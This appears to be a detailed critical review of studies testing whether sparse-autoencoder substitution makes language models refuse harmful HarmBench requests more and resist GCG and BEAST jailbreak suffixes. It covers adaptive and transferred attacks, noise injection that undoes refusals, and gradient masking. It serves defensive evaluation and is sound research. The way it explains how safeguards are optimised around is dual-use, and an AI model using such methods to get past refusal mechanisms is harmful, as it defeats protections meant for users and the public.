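Saiyed and colleagues mainly studied jailbreak attacks, but they also gave each model about 218 harmful requests with no adversarial suffix. They took the requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and ran each model with and without an SAE at one intermediate layer. The table gives the harmful compliance rates.

| Model | SAE at layer | Without SAE | With SAE | Change (points) |
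|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 13.8% | 8.3% | −5.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19 | 29.6% | 1.8% | −27.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 34 | 52.8% | 33.5% | −19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 18.8% | 26.1% | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 21.6% | 10.1% | −11.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 48.6% | 16.1% | −32.5 |

The average fell from 30.9% to 16.0%. So substitution changes how often models answer harmful requests, sometimes by a lot. Model size doesn't predict the size of the change. The model the SAE was trained on doesn't explain the direction either, since both Llama SAEs were trained on the chat versions, yet harmful compliance rose in one model and fell in the other. The rise in Llama-3.1-8B is small enough that chance could account for some of it.

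These totals don't show which requests the models treated differently. In Gemma-2-2B, the rates correspond to about 30 harmful answers without the SAE and 18 with it. The model may have stopped answering 12 requests and changed nothing else, or it may have stopped answering 20 and started answering 8 that it used to refuse. The published rates would be the same either way, but the second outcome would worry a developer much more.

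The effect also depends on the layer. With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, harmful compliance was 12.2%, far above the 1.8% at layer 19 but less than half the rate without an SAE. Saiyed and colleagues present the layer 5 result as a side effect of inserting the SAE very early. However, the SAE still reduced harmful compliance at that layer, just by less than at layer 19.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an SAE at layer 27 raised the harmful compliance rate from 18.8% to 23.9%. The depth experiments on Llama used SAEs with 131,000 features, instead of the 65,000 in the main experiment. Saiyed and colleagues write that layers 11 to 19 caused minimal degradation, but they don't give the no-suffix rates for those layers. In the main experiment, however, an SAE at layer 19 of the same model raised harmful compliance to 26.1%. If both observations are right, two SAEs at the same layer can affect the same model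 quite differently, so a result for one SAE may not hold for another.

### Fewer harmful answers or more refusals?

An answer counts as harmful only if the model complies with the request and a judge recognises what it writes as harmful. The replacement could therefore reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse, or by making its answers too vague or garbled to count. A model that writes garbled text about explosives is not safer in any useful sense, because it will presumably also write garbled text about harmless topics such as cooking.

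Saiyed and colleagues appear to report no capability or fluency score with the SAE in place. They discuss a trade-off between defence and utility, but their evidence on clean behaviour is the harmful compliance rate. They also report no test on harmless requests, so they would have missed any increase in over-refusal.

How much this matters depends on the judge. Yeo and colleagues collected failures from Llama-3.1-8B after pushing its features too far, including a reply that repeated the word "the" over and over. A list of refusal phrases counts this reply as a successful jailbreak, while the HarmBench classifier correctly counts it as harmless. If Saiyed and colleagues' rates come from a classifier like HarmBench's, garbled text would lower them. If they come from the phrase list, garbled text would raise them, so the large falls would have to be real refusals. Saiyed and colleagues don't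 specify in their table which of their three judges produced the rates.

For Gemma-2-9B, broken text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The SAE that Chen and colleagues attached to this model lowered its MMLU score by about six points, so the model can plainly still write. An SAE with a different sparsity might do more damage.

The model's output can also fall between a clear refusal and nonsense. *REINS* (2026), which describes a defence that steers SAE features, separates the features behind a harmful answer from those behind a refusal, because suppressing the first set doesn't guarantee a coherent refusal. Treating both sets as a single signal can make the model produce "weak and unstable text". Substitution wasn't designed to suppress harmful answers or to produce refusals, so it could easily remove some of what the model needs for a harmful answer without making it refuse.

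Mistral-7B had the largest fall in percentage points and is perhaps the most doubtful case. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025) reports that the chat version of a 7B Mistral model gave harmful outputs to 70% of the paper's harmful prompts without any intervention. The paper concludes that the model didn't seem to have a refusal mechanism from safety training. Saiyed and colleagues don't specify which version of Mistral-7B they used, but if it was similar, the SAE had little refusal to strengthen, and lost capability is a more plausible explanation for the fall.

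It is unclear whether the Gemma models had been trained to refuse. Google publishes each Gemma-2 model in a pretrained version and a chat version, whose name ends in "-it". Saiyed and colleagues don't state which version they ran, but they list the models without this ending, and their Gemma SAEs were trained on the pretrained versions. A pretrained model continues text and has had no refusal training, so if they used the pretrained versions, the falls for Gemma reflect changes in the kind of continuation the model writes and have little to do with refusal.

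The high starting rates are consistent with that possibility but don't establish it. Gemma-2-27B gave harmful answers to 52.8% of the requests before any intervention, while Shahani and Scheutz measured 2% for its chat version. Part of the gap is explained by Shahani and Scheutz using a different judge and choosing prompts that models usually refuse. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was also higher, at 18.8% against their 1%, although both teams tested its chat version. Prompt format could also contribute, since Yeo and colleagues found that chat models refuse much less when the markers at the end of the user's turn are missing.

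The two Llama models are therefore the best evidence on refusal proper, because their chat status isn't in doubt. They moved in opposite directions.

### Random noise in place of an SAE

An SAE's reconstruction error disturbs a model's activations. Shahani and Scheutz disturbed them more crudely, by adding Gaussian noise at every layer during generation, and measured how often chat models gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify the replies, and ran each noise level 12 times.

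| Chat model | Unsafe replies without noise | Highest average with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

Random noise increased unsafe replies in all seven models. The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 27%, but the detailed results include rises of about 30 percentage points for the Llama models. The noise contained no information about safety, yet it undid a good share of the refusals.

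The method exaggerates how easily noise weakens refusal. Shahani and Scheutz chose the noise range separately for each model, looking for levels that changed the score significantly but left the text readable. Because they selected levels for their effect, they were almost certain to find a significant one. The score's steady rise with noise in most models is better evidence than the significance tests. The results show that such a range exists for these models, but not that any small disturbance weakens refusal.

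The increase is also uncertain because Llama Guard may misclassify incoherent text. Shahani and Scheutz acknowledge that it may label such text harmful, which would inflate the increase, and they checked replies by hand to limit the problem. Yeo and colleagues used a later version, Llama Guard 3, and give examples of nonsense that it flagged as unsafe. But they also write that it often gives incoherent text a low risk score, so the error could go in either direction.

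Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, went straight from coherent refusals to empty or incoherent output as the noise increased, with no range in which it gave readable harmful answers. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its developers embedded safety more deeply by including harmlessness in the reward for reinforcement learning. This is reasonable, but it rests on one model, which also had far more pretraining data than Qwen2. A disturbance can reduce the number of harmful answers by leaving a model unable to write coherent text, and a test that counts only harmful answers would miss this.

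### Why noise and substitution might differ

Noise made models comply with more harmful requests, while substitution made most of them comply with fewer. No experiment has tested both on the same models with the same prompts and judge, so any explanation of the difference is conjecture.

Part of the increase may come from the models' initial compliance rates. Suppose each harmful request produces a refusal score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the model complies when the score falls below a threshold. Adding symmetric noise that doubles the variance of the scores would raise a compliance rate of 1% to 5% and a rate of 30% to about 36%, but leave a rate of 50% unchanged. Noise can only raise a rate that starts below 50%, because more requests are on the refusing side of the threshold and can cross it. Shahani and Scheutz used prompts that models usually refuse, so most of their models'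 compliance rates had little room to fall. Yi's rate started at 30% and rose by only 5 points.

This simple model doesn't explain why substitution reduced harmful compliance from 29.6% to 1.8%, since symmetric noise could not cause that drop. Substitution would have to push the scores of most requests towards refusal, or prevent harmful answers in some other way.

The replacement could shift refusals in a consistent direction, because the reconstruction error isn't random. An SAE keeps the features that are strongly active and drops weaker ones. Kissane and colleagues found that an SAE trained on web text has features for words such as "bomb", and the reconstruction might preserve these better than subtler information about the context. A chat model that receives the alarming word with less of its context might refuse more readily. If so, it should also refuse more of the harmless requests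 that contain alarming words, which would be easy to check.

A systematic error could also push the other way, and it wouldn't need to be large if it lay along the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) disturbed the residual streams of three chat models with the refusal direction and with 99 random vectors of the same length. They compared how far each shifted the model from a refusal towards a compliant answer, and concluded that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible disturbance. Ninety-nine random vectors are a weak test of the worst case, since nearly all of them will be almost perpendicular to the directions that matter. But the comparison is consistent with the idea that random noise has to be large to affect refusal, while a small error in the wrong direction can be enough. The rise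 in Llama-3.1-8B might be an example of this, although Saiyed and colleagues didn't measure the error along the refusal direction.

Substitution also disturbs the residual stream at only one layer, so later layers may repair some of the damage, perhaps using the dormant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found. Noise added at every layer would disturb those features too.

Substitution may simply be the larger disturbance. In Qwen2, unsafe replies rose from 12% to 26% as the noise increased, then fell to 19% at the highest level. If harmful answers generally increase at first and then decline as the text deteriorates, an SAE that lowers harmful compliance may have disturbed the model beyond the point where harmful answers peak. Measuring fluency would help distinguish this from a real shift towards refusal, as would a comparison with noise of the same size as the reconstruction error,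 added at the same layer. Gurnee made that comparison in GPT-2, which has no refusal training, so the natural next step would be to repeat it in a chat model responding to harmful requests.

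## Does the replacement make a model harder to jailbreak?

Saiyed and colleagues tested six models and found that replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction of it made all six harder to jailbreak with GCG and five harder to jailbreak with BEAST. The size of the effect depended heavily on the SAE and the layer. Their explanation for the effect is less well supported than the effect itself.

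### The experiment

They used the same six models as in their test on plain requests, each with its weights unchanged and one pretrained SAE in a middle layer. They also reused the 218 or so HarmBench requests, but added an adversarial suffix to each. GCG optimised a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, while BEAST ran a beam search of width 15 to a depth of 20 tokens.

The attacker had full access to the SAE, so GCG's gradient passed through it. By the chain rule,

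$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat h}\;\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h}\;\frac{\partial h}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the suffix and $\mathcal{L}$ is the attack loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the harmful reply the attacker wants. Without an SAE, $\hat h = h$ and the middle factor drops out.

For each model, they made one set of suffixes against the plain version and another against the version with the SAE, then ran both sets on both versions. The table leaves out the results for suffixes made against the SAE version and run on the plain one.

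| Model | GCG: made for plain, run on plain | GCG: made for plain, run with SAE | GCG: made for SAE, run with SAE | BEAST: made for plain, run on plain | BEAST: made for SAE, run with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 13.8% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 16.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 31.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 12.4% | 17.0% |
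| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 26.0% | 8.8% |

They report that the median attack success rate (ASR) was lower for the SAE versions than for the plain models, at 19.05% versus 55.0% under GCG and 9.7% versus 19.35% under BEAST. The attacker optimises against the version under test, so the attacks on the SAE versions are adaptive, meaning they are designed against the model with the tool in place. The medians calculated from the per-model results match the reported ones exactly for BEAST. For GCG they are 53.2% for the plain models and 20.0% for the SAE versions, a discrepancy too small to matter.

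With the SAE, GCG's attack success rate fell by 29 to 39 points in every model, a narrow range for models of such different sizes. BEAST was a much weaker attack than GCG even without the SAE, and it succeeded slightly more often against Llama-3.1-8B when the SAE was added.

GCG's average success rate dropped by about 36 points, but part of that drop is unrelated to the suffixes, because the average rate for plain harmful requests also dropped by 15 points. In Mistral-7B the two drops are nearly the same size (37 points with a suffix and 33 without), so the SAE seems to have made the model give fewer harmful answers in general. As noted earlier, the Gemma versions may have had no refusal training, in which case the suffix was not overcoming a refusal.

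Attaching the SAE protects Gemma-2-9B less well when the attacker optimises with it in place. Suffixes optimised against the plain model succeed 77.3% of the time on that model and 9.2% of the time once the SAE is attached, but suffixes optimised with the SAE attached succeed 38.1% of the time. On the two Llama models, suffixes optimised with the SAE attached do worse than those transferred from the plain model. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the search may have been too weak.

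On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, which involve no optimisation, the mean attack success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% when scored by the HarmBench classifier. The other two judges' scores showed little or no improvement.

### Suffixes made on other models

An attacker who cannot download a model can still make a suffix on a different model and try it on the target. Saiyed and colleagues tested each model's suffixes on the others. The table gives the median ASR over all pairs of models.

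| Suffix made on | Run on | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain models | Other plain models | 8.75% | 15.25% |
| Models with an SAE | Other models with an SAE | 2.65% | 5.35% |
| Plain models | Models with an SAE | 7.50% | 8.20% |
| Models with an SAE | Plain models | 12.65% | 11.90% |

Attacks transferred less well among models with an SAE than among plain ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for GCG (6.25% to 13.75% for plain models, 1.25% to 8.20% with SAEs) but don't quite overlap for BEAST. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they come from resampling pairs of models as if the pairs were independent, when every model appears in many pairs.

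The last two rows show that suffixes made on plain models do badly against models with an SAE, and that suffixes transfer better in the other direction. Saiyed and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that the SAE changes the geometry of transferable attacks and doesn't merely filter the output. But a filter alone would produce the same asymmetry, because it would lower the success rate of any attack on the filtered model and leave the plain model as vulnerable as before.

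Under GCG, suffixes made on models with an SAE succeeded against plain models more often than suffixes made on plain models did (12.65% against 8.75%). The comparison isn't fair, because only the last two rows include pairs of the same model with and without its SAE. For instance, suffixes made on Llama-3.3-70B with its SAE succeeded on plain Llama-3.3-70B 42.7% of the time. Under BEAST, suffixes made on plain models succeeded more often.

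All these rates are low. Plain models gave harmful answers to 31% of requests on average with no suffix, so a transferred suffix typically made the attack less likely to succeed. The transfer results therefore mostly compare failed attacks.

### Sparsity and depth

Saiyed and colleagues then varied one setting of the SAE at a time. With one exception, the results are for transferred suffixes, so they don't show how well an attacker would do by optimising against each SAE.

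For sparsity, they attached SAEs with 16,000 features and different values of L0 to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

| L0 (active features per token) | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for plain, run with SAE | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Made for SAE, run on plain | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

Fewer transferred attacks succeeded with sparser SAEs, but even the densest SAE cut the success rate from 77.3% to 21.2%. The rates in the bottom row also mostly rise with L0. This makes sense because a model with a denser SAE behaves more like the plain model, so suffixes made on one should work better on the other.

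They found the same trend in Llama-3.1-8B, but it is based on only a few successful attacks. With either 32 or 64 active features, one of 218 attacks succeeded (an ASR of 0.5%). With either 128 or 256, five succeeded (2.3%).

They call this a dose–response relationship, which fits the Gemma results, but it is unclear whether sparsity is the cause. Lowering L0 makes the code sparser but also makes the reconstruction worse, and a bad enough reconstruction would disrupt a delicately optimised suffix regardless of sparsity. A 20-token string tuned to one exact model is probably among the first things to break. They don't report the rate for plain requests. They also don't report any measure of capability at each L0, so it is unknown how much capability the model lost in reaching the 0.9%.

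The choice of layer made an even larger difference. In Gemma-2-9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 3.7% at layer 10, 13.9% at layer 20, 8.1% at layer 30 and 51.4% at layer 35. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen2.5-7B, a seventh model used only for this comparison. Without an SAE, the attacks on Qwen succeeded 58.8% of the time.

| SAE at layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
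|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 31.6% |
| 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 11.0% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| 19 | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| 23 | 7.3% | 59.6% |
| 27 | 6.0% | 53.7% |

An SAE in a late layer gives much less protection, and in Qwen it gives essentially none. But earlier isn't always better, since an SAE at layer 3 of Qwen did far worse than one at layer 7. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that an early SAE disrupts the attack before the model has fully formed the features the attack depends on. That may be right, but an early disturbance also has more layers to grow through, so almost any distortion would tend to have a larger effect at layer 7 than at layer 27.

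The exception is layer 19 of Qwen, where they also made suffixes with the SAE in place. These succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the transferred suffixes, so knowing about the SAE helped the attacker a little.

### Two SAEs at the same layer

Two experiments gave conflicting results for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. With an SAE at this layer, suffixes made for the plain model succeeded 22.5% of the time in the main experiment and 0.5% of the time in the depth experiment. Both experiments used the same model, layer, attack and number of requests, and the SAE is the only known difference.

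The SAE in the main experiment matches a release by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in name, layer and base model. Goodfire trained that SAE on chatbot conversations and reports an L0 (the average number of active features) of 91. The SAE in the depth experiment has twice as many features and was trained mostly on web text, with some conversations. Sparsity is unlikely to explain the gap, because 91 falls between the settings of two SAEs from the second collection, which let through 0.5% of attacks with 64 active features and 2.3% with 128.

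Goodfire's SAE is also unusual because the company removed what it calls toxic features before releasing it. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, it deleted about 30% of the features from the Llama 8B SAE and 3.5% from the Llama 70B one. These figures include dead features, and most of the harmful features it deleted concerned graphic descriptions of crime. The SAE can no longer represent what a deleted feature stood for, so that content becomes part of the reconstruction error, which substitution discards.

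Llama-3.1-8B with this SAE may therefore lose some of the information in descriptions of crime. It might then write worse harmful answers, or it might fail to detect that a request is harmful, which would fit the rise in harmful compliance on plain requests. The main Llama results therefore don't show the effect of a neutral reconstruction. This matters more for the 8B model than for the 70B one, where Goodfire deleted far less.

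A success rate of 0.5% is low enough to raise the question of whether the model was still writing coherent replies. Nobody else appears to have repeated the attack experiment, so the comparison between these two SAEs is the closest thing to a replication. Their results disagree, which suggests that how well adding an SAE defends a model depends on the SAE used.

### The bottleneck hypothesis

Saiyed and colleagues attribute their results to a representational bottleneck. They argue that forcing the activation through a sparse code leaves an attack fewer directions in which to push the model, so a working suffix is harder to find.

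The algebra of an SAE gives this some backing. For an encoder that zeroes negative entries and passes the rest through,

$$\frac{\partial \hat h}{\partial h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, D\, W_{\mathrm{enc}},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active feature and a 0 for every other. The rank of this product is at most the number of active features. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries, so without an SAE it can move in 3,584 independent directions, and later layers receive every one of them. With 11 active features, a small change to the activation reaches the later layers along at most 11.

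This holds only while the same features stay active. Swapping a token is a large change that can switch many features on or off at once. The bottleneck therefore limits the information an attacker can get from the gradient more strictly than it limits what the attacker can do.

The empirical evidence comes from an analysis of features and an analysis of gradients. In the first, the researchers listed the most active SAE features for each adversarial suffix and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.36 between two adversarial suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and random text. For lists of 100 features, that would be about 53 and 17 shared features, respectively. The researchers conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and that this explains why suffixes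 transfer between models.

Their detailed results undercut this conclusion. Random texts have an overlap of 0.33 with one another, almost as much as adversarial suffixes do. In four of the six combinations of attack and model, the random texts overlap at least as much as the suffixes. The comparison shows that adversarial suffixes differ from ordinary text, which is unsurprising for optimised nonsense, but it doesn't show that they are unusually alike. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, with suffix overlaps of 0.37 (GCG) and 0.46 (BEAST) against 0.28 for random text.

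The gradient analysis follows GCG over its 500 steps.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, plain | Llama-3.1-8B, with SAE | Gemma-2-9B, plain | Gemma-2-9B, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between successive gradients | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Attack loss | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Effective rank of the gradient | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Largest singular value ÷ second largest | 24.0 | 28.2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

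Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that carry the gradient, and the last row measures how far the strongest direction dominates the next. If the SAE concentrates the gradient in fewer directions, effective rank should fall and the strongest direction should become more dominant. Both happen in Llama, by modest amounts. Neither measure changes significantly in Gemma, although the SAE blocked the most transferred attacks in that model. In both models, a single direction already accounted for about 98% of the gradient's variance without the SAE, so the SAE had little room to concentrate the gradient further.

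The other two measures do change in both models. Successive gradients become much more alike, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the search has stagnated. It probably has, but a search that is stuck for any reason keeps computing similar gradients, so the similarity is more a result of the attacker's difficulty than a cause of it.

The attack loss rises by 0.26 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Some of this may happen because an SAE makes a model worse at predicting text in general, including the harmful reply that the attacker wants. The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained raised the loss on normal text by at least as much. Measuring how much each model's SAE raises the loss on a harmless reply of similar length could help separate this effect from any added resistance to jailbreaks.

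BEAST doesn't use gradients, so changes in the gradient can't explain why it also succeeded less often. If there is a bottleneck, it has to limit the attacks themselves as well as the search for them.

### Why packed features might make a model vulnerable

Research on adversarial examples gives a more general reason to expect a sparse code to interfere with attacks. Adversarial examples are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but a neural network gets them wrong. One explanation is that they arise from superposition, in which a network packs many features into too few dimensions.

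Suppose later layers detect a feature $t$ by taking the product of the activation with its direction $v_t$. If the activation is a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length 1 and with strength $a_i$, the result is

$$v_t\cdot h = a_t + \sum_{i\neq t} a_i\,(v_t\cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference. On normal inputs, few features are active and the small overlaps $v_t\cdot v_i$ partly cancel, so interference stays low. An attacker can choose an input that makes it high. If 200 features each overlap with $v_t$ by 0.05 and the attacker activates each of them at a strength of 0.1, the interference adds up to $200\times 0.1\times 0.05 = 1$. Later layers then respond as if feature $t$ were active at full strength, although $a_t$ is zero.

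The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reports that a tiny network's vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper was cautious about whether superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the causal link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions. They trained small networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions and controlled superposition by varying how rarely each feature appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped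 when features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

They then studied ResNet18, an image classifier. Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in a network like this, so they used SAEs to measure it indirectly, reasoning that activations are easier for an SAE to reconstruct when fewer features overlap. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed activations from the attack-resistant versions of the classifier more accurately.

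Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the angles between a small network's features to predict the best possible attack on it. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that its features didn't need to overlap, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

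Stevinson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Features that often occur together in the training data constrain one another's arrangement, so networks trained on similar data can end up with similar interference. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the data left the arrangement free, compared with 98% when the data almost completely determined it. In image classifiers with a narrow layer near the output, the angles between classes still predicted an attack's side effects. For example, an attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship". The correlation between prediction and attack was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, which is enough for all ten classes. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but explicitly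 do not claim that it is necessary.

### What this predicts for substitution

At first sight, an SAE should remove the attack in the example, which consists of 200 weak activations, because SAEs are designed to discard weak activations. With a threshold of 0.5, it would set all 200 to zero, and the interference would disappear from the reconstruction. The results for Gemma suggest that a sparser SAE would remove more of the interference.

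But the attack can fool the encoder in the same way as the later layers. If feature $t$ is in the SAE's dictionary and the encoder detects it by a similar product, the encoder also gets a value of 1, which is above the threshold. It therefore treats feature $t$ as active, and the decoder adds $v_t$ to the reconstruction at full strength. The later layers get a value of 1 again, so the replacement doesn't weaken the attack. Real encoders are trained to do better than a plain product, but they are far from immune. Li, Srinivas and colleagues found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to the input can manipulate SAE features.

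So the theory predicts protection mainly against attacks on directions that the dictionary lacks, and there may be many such directions. In a synthetic test where the true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE that misses most of a model's features would block many attacks, but it would also discard much of what the model needs. The superposition account would then predict much the same results as the suspicion that the SAE simply damages the model.

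The theory does fit the effect of depth. Gorton and Lewis point out that interference compounds, because false activations at one layer are inputs to the next. An SAE in an early layer would act on the attack while it is still spread over many weak activations. By a late layer, the interference may have built up into a few strong ones, which an SAE is designed to keep. The theory would also explain why attacks transfer weakly among models with SAEs, since separately trained dictionaries would discard different things.

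*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) provides more direct evidence on an error-preserving edit. The researchers clamped SAE features so that a model refused harmful requests, then optimised perturbations that stopped it refusing despite the clamp. They split each perturbation's effect into parts and replayed the parts separately. Replaying the change in the reconstruction error alone nearly reproduced the whole effect, while replaying the changes in the SAE's features mostly did not.

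Those perturbations worked through the part of the activation that substitution removes. If GCG suffixes made on a plain model do the same, substitution should stop most of them, and an attacker who optimises with the SAE in place should succeed more often than those suffixes do, by working through the features instead. Gemma-2-9B's rates of 77.3%, 9.2% and 38.1% follow that pattern, but the Llama models' rates don't. The theory also comes mostly from toy networks and image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. A jailbreak suffix makes a larger change by adding 20 whole tokens, and no one has yet measured how much of its effect on a language model comes through the part that substitution removes.

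## Is the added robustness real, or did the attacks get weaker?

An attack can fail because the model resists it or because the attacker searched badly, and a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between the two. On both Llama models with an SAE attached, the attack expected to be strongest did worse than asking directly, so its ASR is not a good measure of those models' robustness. On the Gemma models, the attack performed as expected, which makes the reported gain in robustness easier to believe.

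### Gradient masking

Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from image classifiers. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how to change an image so that the classifier makes a mistake. Gradient masking occurs when a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, although images that fool the classifier still exist. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that such a defence makes successful attacks harder to find without making the network any more accurate against them. A defence can also mask gradients and improve robustness at the same time, in which case part of the measured gain is real.

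*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. The paper's attacks defeated one of the seven partially and six completely, leaving those six classifiers with 0% to 9% accuracy. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better of them kept 47% accuracy under attack. So some robustness is real, and researchers can use good attacks to distinguish it from masking.

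Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- An attack that takes a single step along the gradient beats one that takes many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- An attack that may change the input without limit still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds successful inputs where the gradient finds none.
- Allowing larger changes to the input doesn't raise the success rate.

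These are all signs of a poor search, because an attacker with more information or more freedom can always use the weaker attack and so should never do worse.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into a longer checklist. If a gradient-based attack does worse than one that uses no gradients, they regard that as "strong evidence for gradient masking". They also recommend doubling the number of search steps, because a higher success rate would mean the first search had stopped too early. For a defence that adds layers to a network, they suggest transferring attacks from the undefended version, as Saiyed and colleagues did.

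Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass all these checks and still be useless. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about the five signs, which other researchers had begun to treat as a conclusive test. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence works, although finding one is informative.

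### How an SAE could mask gradients

Saiyed and colleagues stress that their SAEs are differentiable and don't block gradients. This rules out only masking that leaves no gradient to follow. A defence that uses only differentiable operations can still mask gradients by accident, if following the gradient doesn't lead to the best attack overall. Carlini and colleagues call such components differentiable but "not usefully-differentiable".

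An SAE could weaken gradient-based attacks because of its inactive features. The encoder computes a score for every feature and sets negative scores to zero. If a feature's score is −0.2, a very small change to the input leaves the feature off, so the gradient through it is zero. Suppose the model would comply with a harmful request if this feature reached 0.5, and a different token in the attacker's suffix would raise it that far. An attacker can't learn this from the gradient, because the gradient is also zero for a feature whose score is −50 and which no suffix could turn on.

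Nearly all of an SAE's features are off at any moment. One of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 68 are active per token (its L0), so more than 99% are off. JumpReLU and TopK encoders add another difficulty because their features jump from zero to a sizeable value, which the gradient doesn't register. These jumps can't explain the Llama results, though, because the code published by Saiyed and colleagues describes the encoders of both Llama SAEs as plain ReLUs.

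The bottleneck hypothesis starts from the same algebra, but under it fewer successful suffixes exist once the SAE is in place, whereas masking means that they exist and the search misses them. Both would produce the repetitive gradients and higher attack loss that Saiyed and colleagues measured and call "optimization stagnation", so only the results of attacks can distinguish them.

Optimising through an SAE is possible for some purposes. Li and colleagues used tiny changes to the input to manipulate SAE features in most of their test scenarios, while barely altering the model's own activations. They were trying to change the features rather than overcome a refusal, but the encoder didn't stop their search from working.

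### Asking plainly, reusing a suffix or making a new one

The table compares three ways of getting a harmful answer from each model with its SAE attached. The suffixes come from GCG.

| Model with SAE | No suffix | Suffix made for the plain model | Suffix made for the model with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
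| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

An attacker who can tailor a suffix to the model can also reuse an old one or leave the suffix out, so the rate in the last column should be the highest in every row. It is the highest for the Gemma models, but it is the lowest for both Llama models and only equals the plain-request rate for Mistral-7B.

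On Llama-3.1-8B, the tailored suffix did 11.9 points worse than no suffix. That is about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On Llama-3.3-70B, the gap was 4.6 points, which is less than two standard errors. The reused suffix beat the tailored one by 12.6 points on that model, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the published error bar for the reused suffix implies about 145 requests instead of 218, so the two rates may not cover the same requests. The tailored suffix's 8-point advantage on Gemma-2-27B is also less than two standard errors, so the attack clearly worked only on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

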